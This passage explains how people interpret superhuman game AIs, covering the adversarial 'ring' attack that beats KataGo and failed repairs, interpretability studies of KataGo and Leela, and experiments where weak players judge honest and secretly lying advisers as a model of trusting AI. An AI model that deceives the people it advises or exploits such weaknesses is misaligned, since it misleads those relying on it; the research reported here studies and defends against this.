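3. The attacker fills the ring's liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere, then captures it.

KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person of its normal strength would find trivial, but its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

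More search helped KataGo, but not enough. Its search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. The attacker used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost, each from the last moment it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

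The attacker could beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but was otherwise a poor player. It ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games, then used the method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, and won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo received two extra stones when he beat KataGo in ordinary play.

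Few explanations of a superhuman model have passed a teaching test so clearly. Pelrine had to win games, whereas the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study scored a point for agreeing with AlphaZero. Other people have since beaten several other strong programs in the same way. But a player can follow the three stages without knowing why KataGo leaves the ring undefended.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it found slightly different rings that KataGo still misjudged.

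Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued this work with later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, adds a result for a longer search.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Win rate of a retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

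These figures show that each repair worked against the known attack but failed against the next one. They do not mean that KataGo was getting worse, because the attackers also differed.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two repairs of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repair therefore made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it.

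For the other repair, the researchers changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. They trained a Go program with a transformer, which lets distant points exchange information directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker used the ring attack to beat it in 78% of games.

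In the version published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues still report that no repair withstood new attacks. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, and a recent release added support for transformers, so the attackers' win rates against today's networks could be lower. But the experiment with a transformer gives little reason to expect that changing the design alone will stop the attacks.

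### Why players had not described it

KataGo could not correctly evaluate a ring of stones. People had studied it since 2019 and professionals used it daily, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before their program did. This looks bad for interpreters, who had spent years explaining KataGo's moves without mentioning the weakness.

In their defence, the interpreters were explaining ordinary play. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack, KataGo's creator David Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Someone who reviewed three games a day would see about one a year at most, and would then have to notice that KataGo's evaluation was wrong. An explanation of why an early corner invasion works doesn't involve such rings, so the attack doesn't refute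 it.

The Go community also knew about more common weaknesses, which people found through normal games. Many programs used to misplay a complicated opening pattern called the Flying Dagger, and developers fixed this with targeted countermeasures.

This defence does not cover broader claims about what KataGo understands. The essayist had been "utterly certain" that such programs had a robust grasp of liberties and of which groups are safe, because these are among the first things a human player learns. Thousands of good moves in ordinary games had supported that belief, but those moves were equally consistent with a concept that fails on rings. Anyone using KataGo's display to comment on one of the attacker's games would have had to find reasons for a 99% win estimate that was badly wrong.

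Interpreters usually ask why a program's move is good, so they are unlikely to look for its bad ones. The attacker's training rewarded it only for beating KataGo, which encouraged it to find bad moves. An interpreter who makes claims about the program in general needs to test them on positions that normal games do not produce.

### Why KataGo makes the mistake

Wu's comment also proposed a cause. Each layer of the network passes information between neighbouring points, so the network may count a long group's liberties by adding them up from stone to stone. This works if the group has ends, but in a ring the count may go all the way around and include the same liberties more than once. In a hypothetical case, a ring with three liberties left might be counted as having six or nine, and so appear safe.

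To test this, Wu edited misjudged positions so that the ring had a gap but still enclosed the smaller group, and KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues similarly swapped the colour of one stone. The swap barely affected the true score and left the best moves unchanged, but it dramatically changed the network's evaluation.

The edits are good evidence that the ring causes the error. They do not show that KataGo counts liberties twice, because any method of judging groups that fails on rings would produce the same result.

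Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations for two positions, one with a complete ring and one in which moving a stone had broken it. The activations were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but in the 26th, a few of the 256 channels (sets of activations that each cover the whole board) differed strongly. Moving the stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. But the researchers did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed, so the channels may only reflect an error that arises earlier.

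The transformer's failure counts against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the problem to information passing between neighbours, though Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. It doesn't count against the other part, that rings are too rare in training for the network to learn them. In a discussion of *Beyond the board*, a summary of the attempted repairs, he adds that fights around rings vary enormously, for example in ring size, the number of liberties and the state of the group inside. A network that has learned to handle some of these fights can still fail on others, which would explain why the repairs keep failing.

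Tseng and colleagues found a second, unrelated weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and KataGo loses far more than two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Wu found that the network's predictions for such positions stayed the same under different versions of the repetition rule, so the network was ignoring the rule.

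This explanation of the mistake is short and passes an intervention test, but it doesn't make the mistake easy to exploit. According to the project website, the attack is hard for people to learn and requires more precision the further KataGo searches.

### Calculation inside a first impression

Studies suggest that networks do some calculation even when they choose a move without any search, a choice that players often call the network's intuition.

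A ladder in Go is a chase across the board in which the fleeing stones are always one move from capture. A single stone far ahead can decide whether they escape, so people usually read the path move by move. KataGo's input includes ready-made information about ladders, but Leela Zero has to work them out. In 2023 Haoxing Du traced Leela Zero's judgement of ladders to a very small set of components, and found by experiment that the judgement depended on them.

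In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for planning in the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They used puzzles whose first move makes sense only because of what follows. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network became much less likely to choose the right move, its choice must have depended on the information stored for that square.

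Although Leela had only been asked for the current move, the square to which the player would move on the next turn was unusually important. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. These results show that Leela can look ahead, but they don't show how often it does, because they come from positions in which it finds a single best line. A 2025 follow-up study by Diogo Cruz found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and along several lines at once, but the extent varied greatly with the position.

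This complicates Sadler's advice, which is to learn from an engine's evaluation because nobody can copy its search. Some of Leela's evaluation apparently includes a short search. So a grandmaster who attributes the network's first choice to a familiar pattern may give a student a good rule of thumb but miss part of what produced the choice.

Simpler methods can't settle such questions. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) fits a formula made of human concepts to the evaluations of Stockfish's network. Such a formula is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the network. Fitting one is therefore a version of the prediction test. The paper then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the concepts. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to every possible combination of the others.

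In an invented example, material alone accounts for 40% of the variation in an engine's evaluations, king safety alone for 30%, and the two together for 60%. Material adds 40 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 35. King safety adds 30 or 20, so its value is 25. The method splits the 10 points of overlap equally, even if the network uses only one of the concepts there. The values summarise the surrogate fairly but can't show how the network reached its evaluations.

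### When no short reason will do

An interpreter may also fail because a choice has no short explanation. Suppose 1,000 positions each offer two plausible moves, and the right moves follow no pattern. There are 2^1000 possible lists of right answers. Only 2^100 rules can be written with 100 zeros and ones, so rules of that length can reproduce at most one in 2^900 of the possible lists. For almost every list, a rule that gets all the positions right must be much longer.

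Chess and Go do have patterns, and in one sense a few lines of code can explain every position by trying every move and every reply. But that program would never finish. A player needs a reason that is both short and quick to apply, and some good moves may not have one. The tablebase wins that experts could not put into words may be examples. Wu says that races between two Go groups to capture each other take so many forms that even professionals who have studied them all their lives find many difficult.

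It is hard to know when an interpreter has reached this limit. Nobody described KataGo's weakness for years, although it can be described in three steps, so a long failure to find an explanation is weak evidence that none exists. The amount of calculation a program needs is also a poor guide, because even with a billion visits KataGo failed in a type of position that people usually handle correctly by checking whether a group is running out of liberties.

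Even that check leaves some work to the player. A student who is told "this group is short of liberties" knows what to count, but still has to count the liberties and work out who will capture first. For many moves, the best explanation may be one that narrows the calculation enough for a person to finish it.

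## Can a learner tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one?

A learner who can't finish that calculation has to take the expert's word for it. The expert may be in a similar position with the engine. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks people can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why". A weaker player lacks the chess skill to check either the engine's reasons or the expert's account of them.

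### Advice from honest players and liars

In October 2023, Zane, a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed an experiment on this problem. A weak player takes advice from three stronger ones, two of whom secretly want the player to lose. The opponent should be strong enough to beat the unaided player, but weaker than the advisers. Zane meant the game to model people taking advice from AI systems that understand more than they do and may not be honest.

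*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports on a first game, in which Alex, a weak player, had one honest adviser and others who lied. Alex was rated very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers 1500 to 1600, and the opposing computer program, by Zane's estimate, 1200 to 1300. At a gap of about 400 points, Alex would expect to score one point in 11 games on his own. He won with the advisers' help, but afterwards he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

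The mistake is easy to understand. At move 21, all three advisers privately thought a bold queen move was best, and Zane, the honest one, recommended it. One of the liars made up a concern that the queen might get trapped, so Alex played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious blunder. At move 30, Zane recommended a pawn advance that led to a winning endgame, but it gave up material and everyone found it suspicious.

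Alex mostly tried to judge the moves, not the advisers. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones, and he avoided positions that looked risky. This worked partly because the liars gave good advice at first to win his trust. The more trusted liar thought 15 more moves would probably have been enough to ruin Alex's game, but the computer's position collapsed too early.

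The second game had the opposite result. The player was a beginner, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. On a liar's advice, the beginner captured a rook and left his queen to be taken. The honest adviser had insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out. The beginner lost, although he said afterwards that he had been sure this adviser was lying. He had also struggled with chess notation.

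So the player who misjudged his advisers won, while the one who judged them correctly lost. Two games are too few to show how often either result occurs, and according to a later comment under *Deception Chess*, the organiser never got beyond two.

Richard Willis tried a quicker version the same autumn in *AI debate*. Willis wrote advice from an honest adviser and a deceptive one, and readers chose a move. In one position, readers could question both advisers. One reader did so at length, then trusted the deceptive one with 75% confidence. A chess engine rated the honest adviser's move at +2 for White and the deceptive adviser's at −2.

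The reader had asked the liar about one of Black's replies, a knight move, but the refutation was a pawn capture. The liar had claimed at the start that this capture lost material for Black. Even with Stockfish's analysis, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning six moves later.

In the other position, readers could only read a prepared debate. The three who gave an answer, including one rated 2100, all preferred the liar's move, though Willis admitted that the two moves were close in strength. An honest adviser can also argue badly for the better move. The strongest reader dismissed part of the honest adviser's case as "total nonsense", and Willis, who had written it sincerely, conceded that the position in question was better for Black than the argument implied.

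### Explanations and wrong advice

Most interpreters are not trying to deceive anyone, so honest mistakes are the more common danger. Larger experiments have tested whether explanations help people notice mistakes made by software. The participants were ordinary people, not chess students, but they also had to decide whether to accept advice.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student had passed a class or whether someone had a high income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older language model. Some also read its explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

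The explanations did not make people more accurate. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect than the neutral ones, so a learner can't avoid the problem just by ignoring explanations that sound too persuasive.

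Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI system gave advice on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was correct for exactly 75% of them. Some people saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw explanations, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, or both explanations and separate verdicts.

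| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People who saw more of the system's reasoning were right more often, but only because they agreed with it more. Between the first and last rows, they followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often and rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often. With advice that is right 75% of the time, the change in accuracy is

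0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points

If the advice had been right only 40% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Every group also did worse than if it had always followed the advice, which was right 75% of the time.

The separate verdicts clearly made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. With explanations alone, the decline was small enough to be due to chance. People did not get better at telling right advice from wrong in either case.

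Other kinds of help look more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies they could see. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations linked a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of the analysis behind them. People judged wrong claims to be less accurate when they had these citations than when they had computer code or no explanation. The study did not measure what people would do with the claims.

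General warnings have done less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person test of three measures, including a permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words. All three reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people both rely on right answers and reject wrong ones. A disclaimer may only make readers more sceptical of everything, since it doesn't give them a source to check.

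A learner's satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is sound. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised chess puzzles with a computer's recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones, such as that a pawn attacked the king and a rook at once. The researchers conclude that almost any explanation, whatever its quality, makes users more satisfied than none. They therefore also tested how well people solved new puzzles without help.

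### What a learner can check

Some parts of an explanation need hardly any expertise to check. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment claiming that a queen move centralises the queen, attacks a bishop and prepares an invasion along an open line. The queen does go to the centre, but it doesn't attack the bishop, and a pawn blocks the line. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can find both errors, but a claim that White has long-term pressure is much harder to check.

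An interpreter's predictions are also easy to check if the learner has an engine. Before anyone runs the engine, the interpreter could take 20 new positions, each with two sensible moves, and write down which move the engine will prefer. Someone who guesses will get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. But if 30 interpreters guess, there is a 47% chance that at least one will get 15 or more right. A learner who hears only about the successful one should ask that interpreter to predict a second set of positions.

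An interpreter with a good score can predict the engine, but may do so by feel rather than for the reasons in the explanation. The learner can test those reasons by trying to predict the engine's choices in new positions from the written explanation alone. If the learner does no better than before, the explanation may be wrong, too vague or too advanced for this learner.

This works in chess because an engine can check a prediction in seconds. Engines were deliberately left out of the advisers' games and Willis's debates, because people who take advice on a really new problem have no such way to check it. Hurricane forecasts can at least be checked within days, so a forecaster can build up a public record.

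Where no referee exists, a learner can ask a second interpreter. Suppose two interpreters are each right about 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%

of cases. If both simply repeat the same source, their agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 70%. Two commentators who watch the same evaluation bar are closer to the second case. People can also make the same mistake without copying each other, as Alex's three advisers did about the queen move.

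Learners are likely to overrate such agreement. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car study, the AI system was right equally often whether its verdicts from photographs and technical data agreed or conflicted. People still followed its advice more when they saw the two verdicts agree, but the study found no change in their decisions when they saw the verdicts conflict.

When interpreters disagree about a fact, a learner can infer that at least one account is incomplete or wrong. For *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), Matthew Sadler and two other chess experts reviewed puzzles composed by AI and rarely agreed on which were the most compelling. Their tastes differed, and all three could be right about how each puzzle works. But when three experts divided the same 71-move endgame into different phases, a student had good reason to doubt that the phases were real.

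### Who chooses the interpreter

A learner can also find out who chose and paid an interpreter, even without knowing the subject. A chess player who hires a second to help prepare for games uses the advice against a strong opponent and may lose because of it. Viewers rarely find out whether a commentator's reason was right, and a popular streamer can earn a living from exciting but shallow explanations.

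Developers often choose the people who explain their systems, because only the developer can offer access. DeepMind chose Sadler and Natasha Regan for *Game Changer*. In The Gradient, Derek Metcalf suggests that DeepMind is keen to explain game-playing systems because it expects to need methods of explanation elsewhere. The access improved the book, since nobody outside DeepMind could have run the experiments that Sadler and Regan asked for.

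The same arrangement made the book harder to check, because its readers could not run AlphaZero. A company is also more likely to invite people who find its system interesting than people who find it ordinary, so the public will hear more from the first group even if every interpreter is sincere. This is no reason to doubt Sadler and Regan's honesty. Readers also had some independent evidence, since critics such as Andrew Soltis could replay the published games and anyone could try the same positions on Leela.

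Someone with no connection to the developer would be more independent but would have less to work with. Developers could reduce this conflict by letting a critic choose some of the positions to analyse, or by giving several unconnected experts the same access. OpenAI's Yang–Mills committee had access that outsiders lacked, and its verdict became easier to assess once others could also read the material. An interpreter can help by saying who chose the examples, who could ask for changes to the text, and which requests the developer refused.

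### Can software do the explaining?

Software would give every learner an interpreter, including those who can't afford a coach. DecodeChess already offers this, but Sadler had to pick out one very good insight from about fifty irrelevant remarks. He told The Gradient that engines can always bring out "the key points of a position but never the actual key point itself". The irrelevant remarks could all be true, and a learner who needs the software probably can't tell which remark matters.

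Language models write more selectively, but they also make things up. Hebbar and colleagues had six models explain chess moves to an intermediate player in 325 positions. They split each comment into small claims and had GPT-5.4, itself one of the six models, check these with chess software. In 125 of the positions, they also measured how many of an expert's main ideas the comment included. Four of the models wrote comments both with and without access to Stockfish and other chess tools:

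| Model | Wrong claims without tools | Wrong claims with tools | Expert ideas without tools | Expert ideas with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Labs have released stronger models since, so these error rates may be out of date. The tools made every model more accurate, but even the best comments left out about two-fifths of the experts' ideas. This measure slightly underrates the comments, because they earned no credit for sound ideas that the experts hadn't mentioned.

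The tools made the biggest difference in judging whether a move was good. Of the 265 moves scored for this, 41 were clear mistakes. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but its score implies that only five of them were among the 41. It would have found about six by criticising as many at random. With tools, it criticised 43 and caught all 41. This shows the model can report an engine's verdict accurately, but a learner could get the same verdict directly from the engine.

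The percentages of wrong claims also understate how often the comments fail as explanations. A statement that combined several claims counted as correct only if every claim was true and the claims were connected as stated. Even with tools, only 59.4% of GPT-5.4's statements passed this stricter test. An explanation depends on those connections, since two true facts about a position don't explain a move if they are unrelated.

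Human players usually agreed when the checking model marked a statement wrong, but they often found errors in statements it had accepted. The true error rates are therefore probably higher than reported.

### Why good wording proves little

How much a feature of an explanation tells a learner depends on how much more often sound explanations have it than unsound ones. Suppose that 60% of a program's explanations are sound, and that 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones read well. A learner who reads a well-written one should raise the chance that it is sound from 60% to only

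(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 64%

These figures are invented, but Hebbar and colleagues show that good wording can mislead even an automatic judge. They took 264 chess comments in which at least half of the checkable claims were wrong. An earlier grading system, which used a language model and some engine analysis but did not check each claim, still rated 39.8% of the comments as highly relevant.

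Wording is an even weaker guide to whether an explanation is faithful to the engine. A language model given Stockfish's best moves and ratings has no more access than a human commentator to what happened inside the network. It writes reasons that fit the output, so they may be rationalisations even if every claim about the board is true. A user could test for this by asking the model to explain a false rating. If it does so just as smoothly, its explanations of true ratings are no evidence that those ratings are right.

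A better measure is whether the explanation helps someone play. Cui and colleagues had language models describe an engine's plan for each of 100 chess puzzles, then gave the descriptions to other players, most of them also language models. At each turn, the researchers tried up to three of the opponent's best replies and continued with the one the player handled worst. This tests whether the description still helps when the opponent plays unexpected moves.

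The descriptions improved the language models' results, and the researchers report that they also helped human players. But the models usually did better with the engine's raw list of moves and replies, because the descriptions left out details. Short hints that named a concept, such as "king safety", usually helped little. A learner needs to know what to do about king safety in the current position, and a sentence can sound complete without explaining that.

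### The case for machine explainers

Few learners can get much of a grandmaster's time, but a machine explainer is inexpensive and can take as many questions as a learner has. The learner can ask why the obvious move fails, then ask about the next move and the one after that, without embarrassment. If the program has an engine, it can show a concrete refutation that the learner can play out on a board.

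Asking questions helps a learner only if they ask about the flaw in the explanation. Willis's reader asked many questions, but none about the pawn capture that refuted the liar's move. A program could always show the opponent's strongest reply, even if the learner doesn't ask for it. The reader would then at least have known which line to question, though perhaps still not why the capture worked.

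Researchers can also test a program far more thoroughly than a person. Few grandmasters would agree to explain 325 moves, have every claim checked, and then repeat the process with different tools. A program can be tested this way before anyone relies on it, and the developer can publish the error rate next to its explanations. The rate would apply only to that version and to similar positions, so the developer would have to repeat the test after each update.
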